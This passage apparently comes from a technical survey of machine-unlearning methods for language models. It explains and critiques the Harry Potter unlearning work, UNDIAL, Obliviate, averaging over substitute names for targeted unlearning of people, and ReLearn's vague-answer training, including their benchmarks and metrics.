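The next-token probabilities show whether the method avoids the problem that suppression has with "Hermione". One prompt breaks off just before the headmaster's name, after "Professor". The original model gave a probability of 0.72 to the first piece of "Dumbledore" and 0.28 to the first piece of "McGonagall", another teacher. Suppressing "Dumbledore" would have made "McGonagall" more likely, but with this method both fell. After 20 steps, some of the probability had gone to "Qu" and "Min", presumably for Professor Quirrell and for McGonagall's first name, Minerva. By step 40, all four pieces had disappeared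 from the reported figures. After 120 steps, the two most likely pieces were "N" and "F", at about 0.15 each, and the rest was spread thinly over other beginnings.

The change was less complete for a prompt that mentioned a Defense against the Dark Arts class and ended with "the scar on his". The original model gave "forehead" a probability of almost 1. After 120 training steps, the probability of "hand" had reached 0.62, but the first token of "forehead" still had a probability of 0.19.

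Eldan and Russinovich also tested each technique separately. With the reinforced model alone, familiarity "never dropped by more than a factor of 0.3" (probably meaning 30%) under any settings they tried. This method had no effect on simple prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are", where the baseline is already certain of the answer.

Training with the dictionary alone (α = 0) could match the full method's familiarity score, but only with more damage to benchmark scores, which fell to 0.40 on ARC-Challenge, 0.54 on HellaSwag and 0.61 on WinoGrande. So the dictionary seems to account for most of the forgetting, while the reinforced model mainly reduces the damage needed to reach the same level of forgetting. This may be because the reinforced model catches clues that the dictionary misses, like the potions lesson in the example, so the training can be less aggressive.

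They repeated the experiment on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model trained on synthetic text, after adding the books to its training data. They describe the results as qualitatively very similar but give no figures.

### Some leaks

Eldan and Russinovich found a few prompts that still brought out the old knowledge. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model listed "Hogwarts School for Magic", which it attributed to a "Harry Hex" series by another author. It also gave "Mudblood" as the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents.

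"Who's Harry Potter?" points out that someone could learn the leaked information from Wikipedia without reading the books. It suggests that the leaks may come from material that its training text didn't cover, such as merchandise and the theme park. That may explain why Hogwarts turns up in a list of schools, but it is less convincing for "Mudblood", because the word is in the novels.

### What the familiarity score measures

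For the completion score, GPT-4 wrote 300 prompts from random passages in the Harry Potter books, and the model continued each one. GPT-4 gave its top grade to continuations with names or details unique to the series. The next grade was for details typical of its themes, such as wizards, when nothing in the prompt had suggested them. Lucky guesses and generic text scored zero. As Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, the top grade is worth 1 point and the next 0.2, and the score is the average over all completions.

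On 300 prompts, the final score of 0.007 amounts to about two points. That could be two completions with details from the books, or ten that were merely typical of the genre. The original model's 0.290 amounts to 87 points, so at most 87 of its 300 completions revealed details unique to the books. Since this model knew the books thoroughly, the test failed to detect that knowledge on most prompts.

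The evaluation also has limits. GPT-4 was an inaccurate grader, so Eldan and Russinovich checked the final model's completions by hand. They had also used GPT-4's grades to choose their settings, so the method was partly tuned to the test. The probability score doesn't depend on GPT-4's grading, but it covers only 30 prompts, and the researchers themselves decided which next tokens counted as specific to the books.

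Lynch and colleagues raise a more basic objection. To score highly, a model has to write words specific to Harry Potter, and the training teaches it to avoid those words in this kind of passage. A low score could therefore mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model has stopped using the vocabulary. When Lynch and colleagues applied the same scoring method, the released model scored 0.09, which was 77% below the original, compared with the 98% drop that Eldan and Russinovich's figures imply. Other tests of the released model found much more knowledge than the score suggests.

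Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that their evaluation is limited. They released the model so that other people could try to recover the unlearned knowledge.

### What the method takes for granted

The method depends on the text having distinctive names. Harry Potter is close to an ideal case because so much of what a reader knows about the books is tied to invented words, and a dictionary of those words can cover most of it. Eldan and Russinovich doubt how well the method would work on non-fiction, where the content is less tied to particular terms.

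The method also relies on a helper model whose training data included the books. This is partly why GPT-4 could recognize "Felix Felicis" as peculiar to Harry Potter. A helper wouldn't have this advantage with a private person's records or an unknown novel. Eldan and Russinovich mention preliminary experiments in which a helper without such knowledge could still pick out the right terms, but they report no numbers. They suggest that counting unusual phrases could replace the helper's knowledge.

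Finally, the developer has to accept that the model will forget related material too. Removing what it learned from the Harry Potter novels can also remove what it learned from the Wikipedia article about Harry Potter. In a blog post about the work, Eldan and Russinovich say that fixing this "simply requires" fine-tuning the model on whatever it should have kept. In their paper, they more cautiously call this an assumption. Neither the post nor the paper reports a test, and retraining on an encyclopedia article about Harry Potter could plausibly bring back some of the links that the method removed.

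In practice, the generic prediction approximates a model that has never heard of Harry Potter, rather than one that hasn't read the books. If someone retrained Llama 2 without the novels, its training data would still contain reviews, news stories and fan discussions, so it would almost certainly know that Harry Potter is a fictional wizard. The unlearned model, however, introduced him as a British actor, writer and director. The blog post attributes such inventions to Llama 2's tendency to make up an answer when it doesn't recognize a name. That explains why the answer is fluent and false, but a model that had missed only the books would have recognized this name. The text used for unlearning also included synthetic blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries, which probably made the model forget even more than the books.

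### Simpler targets for individual tokens

Several later methods need neither the reinforced model nor the dictionary, both of which take work to make. They still train the model towards a chosen prediction at each token, but they get that prediction by editing the model's own output.

In Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, the original model reads the text to be forgotten, and the method subtracts a fixed amount γ from the logit of the token that actually comes next. The resulting probabilities are the target, which stays fixed during training. If the original model gave the true token a probability p, the target gives it

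p·e^(−γ) / (1 − p + p·e^(−γ)),

and all the other tokens become more likely by the same factor.

The "Hermione" problem returns because the probability of every word except "Ron" is multiplied by the same factor. In the previous section's example, the probabilities were 0.60 for "Ron", 0.35 for "Hermione" and 0.05 for "her". With γ = 3, they become 0.07, 0.81 and 0.12 in the target. Dong and colleagues describe moving to the model's second choice as the intended effect. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop the model from reciting a memorized passage, as in their main experiment, but it's less useful when the second choice reveals as much as the first.

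The basic version of the method adjusts every token, including ordinary words like the "is" in "my name is". The fixed target limits the harm as long as γ is small. A word with a probability of 0.99 still has a probability of 0.83 in the target at γ = 3, but less than 0.005 at γ = 10.

Dong and colleagues got results consistent with this when they tested GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million parameters, on passages it was known to have memorized. At γ = 3, a measure of how much of the text could be extracted fell from 0.202 to 0.111. The quality of the model's writing on other subjects fell only slightly, from 0.718 to 0.674 on MAUVE, which compares machine-written text with human text. At γ = 10, extraction fell to 0.019, but MAUVE also fell, to 0.450. Raising γ to 30 made little further difference, presumably because the true token's probability in the target was already close to zero.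 Dong and colleagues call the output at these settings high-quality, which seems generous, but NPO did far worse, with a MAUVE score of 0.026 by the time it had reduced extraction to 0.038.

A second version of the method restricts the training to nouns and named entities, which an ordinary grammar parser can find. This gave a better trade-off between forgetting and fluency. The selection is rough, as Dong and colleagues admit, because a parser cannot distinguish sensitive nouns from others. It treats "door" the same as "Dumbledore". *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) avoids choosing words by having a language model write whole alternative answers.

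In *Obliviate*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) choose tokens by position. Their aim is narrower than that of the 2023 method, which Russinovich co-invented. They want the model to stop copying protected text word for word but still be able to discuss it, for example by answering questions about Harry Potter. It hardly matters for this purpose which words change, as long as some do.

With their usual setting, they change one token after every five. At each of these positions, they take the model's ten most likely tokens, remove the most likely one, and rescale the probabilities of the other nine to make the target. At all other positions, a penalty keeps the predictions close to the original ones. They skip tokens that the model predicts with 100% probability, because every alternative has a probability of zero and the choice among them would be random.

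To test the method on text they knew was memorized, Russinovich and Salem trained four open models to recite ten articles of about 380 words each. The treatment shortened the longest word sequence shared by a model's output and the article from over 360 words to four or five. Changing only about 2% of the tokens still shortened it to 68 words. Changing every token lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by 7%, and the model began to repeat words. Without the penalty on the other positions, the model's performance fell sharply.

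They say that performance on standard benchmarks always stayed within 1% of the original. Their figures mostly support this, but one model, Qwen, lost about two percentage points on WinoGrande in both experiments. They also acknowledge that someone could still extract the content of a passage, for instance through a series of yes-or-no questions. This is possible because the method deliberately leaves the knowledge in place.

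*OBLIVIATE* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a much more aggressive method. GPT-4o reads the documents and lists the tokens to remove, and the target sets all their probabilities to zero. Two further losses protect fluency and general knowledge. One trains the model to imitate teacher models trained on similar documents and on documents in other styles, and the other keeps its predictions on encyclopedia text close to the original ones.

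They compared their method with Eldan and Russinovich's 2023 method on the Harry Potter novels. On four-option questions about the series, where guessing gives 25%, the original model scored 37.6%. The older method lowered this only to 33.9%, while the new one lowered it to 25.8%. The new method also did less harm to general knowledge. Accuracy on the MMLU test fell from 46.4% to 45.6% with the new method and to 43.1% with the older one.

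However, the same experiments suggest that the new method far overshoots the generic prediction. Xu, Du and colleagues summed the probabilities that the model gave to the actual tokens of each document from the Harry Potter novels. The sum averaged 2,560 for the original model, 2,161 after Eldan and Russinovich's method and only 7 after the new one. Most words in a novel are ordinary ones like "the" and "said", and a model never trained on the books would still predict many of them. After the new method, the model had almost stopped predicting them in passages from the novels. Xu, Du and colleagues count this as thorough forgetting, which it is for a developer who only wants the text never to reappear. But anyone who compared the model's predictions on these novels with its predictions on other fiction could easily tell which books it had been made to forget.

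## Averaging over many substitute identities

Eldan and Russinovich gave each name one replacement, and their model tended to invent facts confidently. Liu and colleagues wanted to explain why replacing names works and to reduce such inventions. They also wanted to remove less, erasing only the information about one person and keeping everything else on that person's page.

They call this targeted unlearning. The developer supplies a target, such as a person, and documents about it, such as a Wikipedia page. After unlearning, the model should know nothing about the target from those documents but keep everything else it knew, including other facts in the same documents. Their main example is Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian from Rantzau, in Holstein. The model should forget where he came from but still know that Rantzau is in Holstein.

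This goal differs from imitating a model retrained without Wattenbach's page. The retrained model would lack any facts about Rantzau that the original had learned only from that page. Liu and colleagues also want the model to admit that it doesn't know who Wattenbach is, while a retrained model might well make up a biography for him.

### Knowledge as a confounder

Suppose the text so far is "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of". Liu and colleagues call this input X and the next word, "Rantzau", the output Y. A third variable, E, stands for the facts about Wattenbach. E influences X because the writer knew when he was born, and Y because the writer knew where. Statisticians call a variable like this a confounder, and it can make two things correlate even when neither causes the other.

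X also affects Y directly. Anyone who reads "in the town of" can tell that a town's name comes next, even if they have never heard of Wattenbach. The aim is to keep this direct influence and remove X's influence through E.

In reality, E has only one value, (1819, Rantzau). The derivation imagines parallel universes in which Wattenbach is somebody else, born in New York in 1923, for instance. A standard result in causal inference, the backdoor formula, then gives the prediction that depends on the text alone:

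p(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₑ p(Y | X = x, E = e) · p(E = e).

The formula averages the predictions that would follow from the text and each possible set of facts about Wattenbach, weighting each prediction by how common such facts are among people in general. The notation do(X = x) means someone sets the text to x from outside, so its wording reveals nothing about Wattenbach's life. Ordinary conditioning would instead use the weights p(e | x), which would favor lives that began in 1819 because the text mentions that year.

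### Borrowing other people's names

A trained model supplies only one of the predictions in this sum, the one based on the real facts. Liu and colleagues estimate the others by giving Wattenbach other people's identities. At every position in his Wikipedia page, the method works as follows:

1. It replaces "Wilhelm Wattenbach" in the text so far with another name, such as "Paul Marston".
2. The original model reads the altered text after the instruction "Complete the following passage about Paul Marston" and gives a probability for each next token.
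3. Wherever the next token in the page is part of a mention of Wattenbach, the method moves the probability of the substitute name back to the original token.
4. It repeats this with 19 more names and averages the 20 distributions with equal weights.

The average is the teacher distribution. A copy of the model then trains on the original page, with Wattenbach's name in place, to minimize the KL divergence from the teacher at every token. Training takes less than ten minutes on two GPUs.

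Step 2 includes the instruction because the altered text can contradict itself. After the name is changed to Paul Marston, the rest of the page still describes a nineteenth-century German historian, even if that description doesn't fit Marston. When Liu and colleagues left the instruction out, the final model made up more information and was less robust to attacks.

Step 3 solves the problem that made Eldan and Russinovich's model introduce Harry as Jon. To show what happens without this step, Liu and colleagues used famous substitutes, including Donald Trump for the target Dany Robin. When asked for Robin's birth name, the model answered, "Donald Trump's birth name is Donald John Trump".

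The formula averages over the lives of real people, and its derivation suggests using well-known ones like Alan Turing. The experiments instead use 20 random names from GPT-4, such as Elsa Nordström and Theopompus Philotheou, because obscure names removed more of the target knowledge. The original model presumably has little or no knowledge of most of these people, so the teacher distribution is mainly an average of its predictions about people unfamiliar to it. This is a reasonable estimate of what the model would predict about Wattenbach if he were unfamiliar too.

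### Why the average is less certain

Suppose the original model predicts a different birthplace for each of three substitute names. The numbers in this example are invented, and each town counts as a single token.

| Name in the text | Leeds | Uppsala | Naples | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Marston | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Elsa Nordström | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Giovanni Carbone | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
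| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

A model that learned from the Marston row alone would give a probability of 0.80 to Wattenbach coming from Leeds, while one that learned from the average would give no town a probability above 0.30. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures the uncertainty, is 1.02 bits in each of the three rows and 1.90 bits in the average.

The entropy of the averaged distribution is never lower than the average entropy of the individual distributions. The increase comes entirely from disagreement between them, so if the model had predicted Leeds for all three names, averaging would have changed nothing. The increase is at most log₂ N bits for N names, which is 1.58 bits for three names and 4.32 for twenty.

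Liu and colleagues report that answers like "I don't know" emerge as the distribution flattens. Greater uncertainty about the birthplace doesn't by itself explain this, since the model could still pick a town at random. One likely reason is that an admission of ignorance is the same for every name, while the invented birthplaces differ. Suppose that for each name, the model invents a birthplace with probability 0.8 and says "I don't know" with probability 0.2. With one name, the birthplace is the more likely answer. With five names and five different birthplaces, each birthplace falls to 0.16 in the average, while "I don't know" stays at 0.2 and becomes the most likely answer.

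This explanation treats whole answers as single choices, although a model writes one token at a time. It also explains the teacher better than the trained model, which is trained only on encyclopedia text during unlearning and has to carry its uncertainty over to questions. The models in these experiments were chat models that could already decline to answer. A model that hadn't learned to decline might name a random town instead.

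### "Germany is the birth country of ..."

One of the derivation's two assumptions is that the input X influences the output Y and never the other way round. Liu and colleagues give a counterexample in which X is "Germany is the birth country of" and Y is "Wattenbach". The writer presumably had Wattenbach in mind and chose "Germany" because of him, so Y influences X. Averaging over E then no longer isolates the effect of the text.

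The procedure also fails on this sentence for a more practical reason. The name comes last, so the text before it contains nothing to replace. After an instruction to complete a passage about Paul Marston, the original model will probably predict "Paul Marston", and step 3 turns that back into "Wilhelm Wattenbach". The teacher distribution then favors the true sentence. This doesn't remove the fact, though it probably doesn't strengthen it either, because the model in training also gets an instruction that names Wattenbach and can predict his name from that without any information about his birth.

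Most sentences in Wikipedia biographies start with the subject, so the problem seldom comes up in the experiments. For other documents, Liu and colleagues suggest rewriting the text in Wikipedia's style first, but they don't report testing this.

The other assumption is that everything else in the world stays fixed while the facts about Wattenbach vary. This can't be exactly true, because being his birth country is a fact about Germany, and it would be false if he came from New York. An appendix to the paper shows that this affects the weights, which should be the probabilities of different facts about Wattenbach *given* the facts about everything else. Liu and colleagues assume that the weights are uniform across real people's lives. They are far from uniform if the model has learned a list of Rantzau's notable natives that includes Wattenbach, because the list reveals his birthplace.

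*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) similarly argues about unlearning in general that even when a model denies a fact under direct questioning, someone may still be able to infer it from connected facts learned in pretraining. Shah (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that after Eldan and Russinovich's method, facts more entangled with a model's other knowledge were somewhat more likely to leak, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.33. These correlations are weak and concern the single-name method, but averaging over more names still leaves the other entities unchanged.

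### Testing on obscure people

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, Wikipedia Person Unlearning (WPU), of 100 real people whose Wikipedia pages average fewer than 2,000 views a month. They excluded celebrities and former presidents because knowledge about them is entangled with so many other subjects that removing it would damage the model. The results therefore apply to people for whom the assumption of a fixed world is most plausible.

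GPT-4 wrote up to 20 questions about each person from their page. Liu and colleagues kept only the questions that Llama-2-7B-chat answered correctly without the page, and only the people with at least four such questions. This left 476 questions about the targets. Another 1,826 "hard-retain" questions test whether the unlearning affects only the targets, by asking about places, people and organizations linked from their pages, such as Rantzau. A further 493 general questions cover the 100 people with the most-viewed pages.

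The paper shows most of its results as charts, but one table gives GPT-4's scores out of 1. Privacy is high when an answer reveals none of the true facts, and quality is high when it is fluent and relevant. The last column is the share of answers indicating that the information is unavailable.

| Method | Privacy | Quality | Information unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
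| NPO | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Refusal training | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| One name, plain | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| One name, with steps 2 and 3 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Twenty names | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The plain single-name row is Liu and colleagues' reconstruction of the 2023 method without its reinforced model, so it may understate what the full method can do. The last column may also mislead, because the grader had to classify every response as either a specific answer or unavailable information, and it classified most of gradient ascent's gibberish as unavailable information.

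In this table, the instruction and the restored name reduce invention most. Together they raise the share of admissions of ignorance from 0.49 to 0.82, while going from one name to twenty adds only 0.02. Averaging seems to improve the quality of the answers more, although the gain is smaller when Llama 3.1 grades them (0.67 to 0.78) than when GPT-4 does (0.63 to 0.86). The table doesn't specify how many people the models had to forget. Liu and colleagues report elsewhere that models trained with the averaged method admitted ignorance on over 90% of questions, and that averaging made the most difference when the model forgot only two people.

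Better evidence for averaging comes from an experiment by Liu and colleagues that varied only the number of substitute names. They used five pairs of targets and six sets of names, for 30 runs at each number. More names led to fewer inventions, whether the teacher distribution or the trained model answered the questions. Overall performance also rose, and fewer runs turned out badly. With a single name, the outcome depends more on which name the developer chooses.

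The sample answers about Benedetto Varchi, a humanist, historian and poet, show the difference. The plain single-name model described him as a Swiss-Italian mathematician who lived from 1684 to 1743. The single-name model with steps 2 and 3 described him as a Swiss-Italian physician. The model trained on twenty names replied that it couldn't find any information on him.

One hard-retain question was which industries helped the town of Montevarchi grow under the Medici. The correct answer was agricultural trade, wool and silk. The twenty-name model answered wool and silk, while the model with one name and steps 2 and 3 answered wine.

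With refusal training, the model said it didn't know about the targets just as often as with the averaged method, but it also refused many unrelated questions, even though the training included ordinary questions to prevent this. The averaged method used no retain set and kept more of the model's other knowledge, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model still lost some.

The forgetting also carried over to other ways of asking. A combined score for not revealing the facts was 86.4 out of 100 in English, 83.9 in Spanish and 87.0 in French. It didn't fall when questions used a target's alias, though only nine people had one. The score fell to 75.8 under an attack that optimizes extra input vectors until the model starts to comply. Averaging hardly affected these results, since the score for one name with steps 2 and 3 was 87.1 in English and 73.0 under the attack.

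### Unlearning from a made-up biography

The standard procedure trains on the target's real page, so the developer has to hold the information that somebody wants removed. Liu and colleagues also tried running the method on fictitious biographies of the targets written by GPT-4. This removed nearly as much knowledge as training on the real pages.

The biography supplies only the context, so the model is not trained to reproduce the false facts in it. At each position the model learns to match the averaged prediction, whatever the next word in the biography is. The other reason for trying this was that language models tend to rely on what they have memorized even when the text they are given contradicts it. A model with no knowledge of Wattenbach would base its predictions on the text.

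### Ignorance without uncertainty

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, where a stand-in for the retrained model exists. They treated book titles as unlearning targets too. Because a title can hint at a book's contents, GPT-4 wrote substitutes with similar meanings, such as "Slate Tales" for "Shale Stories". They also changed the training on names. A model that doesn't know a book shouldn't be able to complete its title, so when the model is trained on "Shale Stories", the training target after "Shale" is whatever the original model predicts after "Slate".

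Most of the competing methods, including the plain single-name one, failed to reach a forget quality of 0.05. Liu and colleagues' two versions did best when the model had to forget 2 or 20 authors. With 10 authors, NPO, which unlike their methods used retain data, had higher forget quality but lower utility. They reported each method at the training epoch with the best forget quality. Choosing that epoch requires the retrained model, so it wouldn't be possible for a real deletion request.

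With 20 authors to forget, using one substitute name matched the retrained model better than averaging over twenty. Forget quality depends on the ratio between the probabilities of false answers and of the true one. Averaging over many names evened out the differences between these probabilities, so many of the ratios were close to 1. The retrained model's ratios were more extreme. It was never trained on text about these authors, but it still gave some answers much higher probabilities than others, perhaps because of an author's name or the wording of a question.

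Using more names therefore makes the model more likely to answer that it doesn't know, but less like the retrained model, which guesses. When the subject is a real person, "I don't know" seems clearly better, since a confident false biography can itself do harm. Such an answer also attracts little attention, because chat models often say that they can't find an obscure person.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, give another reason not to rely too heavily on matching the retrained model. They trained small models on made-up facts, then removed the facts with several methods other than name changes. Models that matched a retrained reference on the wordings used in training often still retained the facts in other wordings. On average, their loss on these other wordings was 2.82 nats lower than if they had never been trained on the facts, a factor of about 17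 in probability. Yang and Yeung also measured how guessable TOFU's answers are. A model retrained without the authors in TOFU had a loss of roughly 0.5 to 2 on the answers about them, compared with about 8 on entirely new questions and answers. Two models may therefore match well on TOFU only because they make similar guesses.

### Flattening the answers directly

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* that methods of this kind add false connections and leave the true ones in place. They tested a single-name method on ten of the WPU targets with Llama 3.1 (8B). Their version trains on passages the original model wrote about unrelated people, with the target's name inserted, rather than on the target's own page.

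In Sun and colleagues' test, the model admitted ignorance on only 9% of questions about the targets, far below the 82% that Liu and colleagues report for one name. Differences in construction and model could both contribute to the gap. The training also damaged the fact in the Wattenbach example that targeted unlearning is supposed to protect. Asked where Rantzau is, the model placed it in the state of New York. Sun and colleagues trace this error to a training passage in which the United States replaced Germany. Averaging should make such errors less likely, because no single substitute country would get most of the probability, but Sun and colleagues didn't test the twenty-name version.

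Their own method flattens the distribution without substitute names. It generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each target and trains the model to give every option the same probability. On questions about other people, it trains the model to keep its original predictions. A multiple-choice question has only a few options, so the distribution over them can become completely flat, whereas twenty names cover only a small part of the possible answers to an open question.

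The resulting model declined 93% of open questions about the targets, though this rate is partly a result of tuning, because Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model refused. On five-option multiple-choice questions, it was right 19% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 37% for the single-name method and 74% for the original model. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about linked subjects also fell, from 77% to 63%, while the single-name method kept it at 73%.

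*Decouple to Forget*, by Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), applies the targeted idea within a single answer. The method splits an answer into separate facts and deletes the smallest set that would reveal the secret. The model then writes a new answer from the remaining facts and learns to prefer it to the old one. Cong and colleagues use a causal diagram only to guide the design, and explicitly don't claim that it recovers the model's true causal structure. With 20 TOFU authors to forget, they report removing 89% of the targeted knowledge. On the answers that the model should keep, they report a word overlap of 0.83, compared with 0.47 for ReLearn, which trains on vague answers.

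## Vague answers as substitutes

A developer can also write a complete replacement answer for each question and train the model on it in the ordinary way. In ReLearn, Xu and colleagues do this with vague answers, so a model asked for someone's email address talks about communication channels instead. Each replacement answer has to meet three conditions:

- It contains none of the old sensitive content.
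- It is relevant to the question.
- It introduces no new sensitive content.

The last condition rules out an invented email address, which might belong to somebody.

These conditions suit open questions, such as how fans can contact an author, but they are harder to meet for others, such as the yes-or-no question "Does Priya Gupta live in New Delhi?" In the KnowUnDo benchmark, she does, so "yes" repeats the old fact and "no" states a false one. The model can only evade the question or say that it doesn't know, which amounts to a refusal. Evasion can also give the answer away. If the model denies that she lives in Paris or Mumbai but evades the question about New Delhi, the user can infer that she lives there.

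With dates, it is hard to decide how vague the substitute should be. If someone was born on 14 March 1952, "in 1952", "in the 1950s" and "in the twentieth century" are all vaguer than the original answer, but they are true and still narrow down the date. A reply with none of the original content, such as "on a date recorded in official documents", hardly answers the question.

ReLearn has the same problem with places and addresses. Sven Eriksson's address was in Stockholm, and the trained model placed him in "a prominent European city". In one training answer, Isabella Marquez's email address has "a standard address format associated with her name". Her old address was isabella.marquez@futuramail.es, so the answer hints strongly at everything before the @ sign.

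A vague answer can reveal that something is missing. Suppose a user asks which year an author won a prize, and the model answers that it happened at a significant point in the author's career. A person who didn't know would say so or guess. In KnowUnDo, the model should still give an author's awards and birth date precisely, so a vague reply about her address stands out. When asked how fans could reach Priya Gupta, the trained model referred to "a particular individual" and never used her name.

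A vague answer can also be false. Another training answer is that Marquez's contact details are available through official channels. For a real person with an unlisted address, this would be false but would still meet all three conditions.

### Building the training data

Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to write the training data for about $0.42 per benchmark. The model starts from a question and its old answer, such as "What is Isabella Marquez's email address?" and the sentence that gives the address. It then writes four new versions of the question.

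| Variant | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Cover other wordings | "Can you tell me Isabella Marquez's email address?" |
| Contextual | Cover other situations | "What is Isabella Marquez's email address for her professional account at XYZ Corporation?" |
| Noisy | Cover typing errors | "WhaT iz Isabella Marquez's email addres?" |
| Logical | Approach the fact differently | "What contact information does Isabella Marquez have that includes her email address?" |

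The generator made up XYZ Corporation, so the contextual question has a false premise. Logical variants are supposed to reverse the relationship (the effect of Y on X instead of X on Y). This makes little sense for an email address, and the resulting question is just a longer request for the same thing.

The remaining steps are as follows:

1. The generator reads each new question with the old answer and writes a vague reply. Its instructions ask for a professional tone and a relevant but abstract answer, without names, dates, places or addresses.
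2. A language model checks each reply by reasoning through whether it discloses anything private, and answers yes or no. If it finds a risk, the generator writes a new reply.
3. The method splits each vague answer into a beginning and an ending, so the model also learns to complete sentences. "Isabella Marquez can be reached through" becomes the prompt for "conventional electronic communication channels."
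4. It mixes these examples with an equal amount of general question-answering and chatbot data.

The checking prompt treats names, professions, birth dates and awards as public, and parents' names, email addresses and home addresses as private. This largely matches KnowUnDo's division between what to keep and what to forget. On TOFU, where the model must forget everything about certain authors, a reply that gave an author's date of birth would pass the same check. Xu and colleagues report that the checking step involved about 1% to 5% of the data, which could mean that few replies failed the check or that few replies went through it.

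The amount of general data made little difference. Word overlap with the correct answers on the retain set was 0.61 with half as much general data as vague examples, 0.68 with equal amounts, and 0.67 when there was slightly more general data than vague examples.

### The training objective

Let A be the vague examples, G the general data, R the retain set, and p₀ the original model's predictions. ReLearn minimizes the sum of three averages:

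L = mean over A and G of [−log p(y|x)] + mean over R of [−log p(y|x)] + mean over R of [KL(p(·|x) ‖ p₀(·|x))].

The first term covers the vague and general answers, and the other two protect the retain set.

The old answer doesn't appear in this formula, so training lowers its probability only by raising the probability of other words in the same place. Marquez's old answer begins "Isabella Marquez can be contacted", and one of the vague answers begins "Isabella Marquez can be reached". At the fifth word, training raises the probability of "reached" and therefore lowers that of "contacted". But no vague answer contains the words "contacted via email at", so the loss never directly trains what comes after them. If a user supplies those words, the model's reply depends on how far the training has generalized.

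The model does seem to generalize in this way to some extent. The training data contains only variants of the original questions, yet the model usually gives vague answers to the originals too. It gave the reply about Eriksson's European city when completing the words "Sven Eriksson resides at".

### Measuring forgetting and fluency

Papers on unlearning often measure forgetting with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the old answer's words that appear in the same order in the new one. The metric treats all words equally. Marquez's old answer has nine words, counting the address as one. A reply that gives her name and says she "can be contacted via email at her publisher's office" would match eight of them and score 0.89 without revealing the address. A reply with only the address would score 0.11.

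Perplexity, a common measure of fluency, is the exponential of the average −log p over the tokens in an output. It is low when the text is predictable to the model that wrote it, so repetitive nonsense can easily score well. When gradient ascent reduced the answer about Priya Gupta to a string of "at at at", the perplexity was 1.22, compared with 7.43 for the original model's answer and 46.74 for ReLearn's fluent reply.

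Xu and colleagues therefore propose three other measures. Two of them start by calculating what share of the key entities in the correct answer, such as names and places, appear in the model's output. A separate model then checks whether the output contradicts the correct answer.

- The Knowledge Forgetting Rate (KFR) is the share of questions on which the output either covers less than 30% of the entities or contradicts the old answer.
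- The Knowledge Retention Rate (KRR) is the share of questions on which the output covers more than 30% of the entities and doesn't contradict the correct answer.
- The Linguistic Score combines perplexity with Brunet's index, which is lower when the vocabulary is more varied, and Honoré's statistic, which is higher when it is richer.

The 30% threshold is fairly lenient. The original model's answer to a TOFU question about Elvin Mammadov's contribution to fiction contains eight entities, so a model could repeat two of them and still count as having forgotten. Gibberish also counts as perfect forgetting, which is why the fluency measures matter.

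The Linguistic Score is the harmonic mean of σ(−log PPL), σ(−log BI) and σ(log HS), where σ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1. Since σ(−log x) equals 1/(1 + x), and Honoré's statistic is usually in the hundreds or thousands, the formula reduces to roughly

3 / (PPL + BI + 3).

Honoré's statistic has almost no effect on the score. The "at at at" string has a Brunet's index of 128, because it repeats one word 128 times, and scores about 0.02. The original model's answer scores 0.16. ReLearn's reply is a good sentence but scores only 0.05 because its perplexity is high. The measure penalizes repetition, but also the unusual wording that vague answers tend to have.

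GPT-4o also rated fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. The relevance instructions define a good answer as one that acknowledges the question's core themes but need not be precise. ReLearn trains models to give answers much like this, so the relevance scores probably favor ReLearn. The fluency instructions are more neutral.

### Results on private facts and invented authors

The table shows the main results for Llama-2-7B-chat. Forgetting is KFR, retention is KRR, and fluency is GPT-4o's rating of answers about the forget set. The TOFU results are for removing 20 authors.

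| Method | Forgetting, KnowUnDo | Retention, KnowUnDo | Fluency, KnowUnDo | Forgetting, TOFU | Retention, TOFU | Fluency, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.90 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 4.88 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| NPO, retain loss | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.25 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.35 | 4.65 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 3.76 |
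| ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 4.94 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 4.76 |

ReLearn forgets less than NPO with the ordinary retain loss, but it retains much more and writes about as fluently as the original model. On KnowUnDo, it still lost about a quarter of the knowledge it should have kept. On TOFU, it scored slightly higher on retention than the original model, presumably because the test questions are the same as the training questions. KnowUnDo is a harder test of retention because it uses separate test questions and the facts to keep concern the same authors as the facts to forget.

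ReLearn's advantage was smaller on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. On KnowUnDo, it scored 0.86 for forgetting and 0.66 for retention, compared with 0.94 and 0.59 for NPO with the retain loss. ReLearn still scored much higher for fluency, at 4.87 against 1.85.

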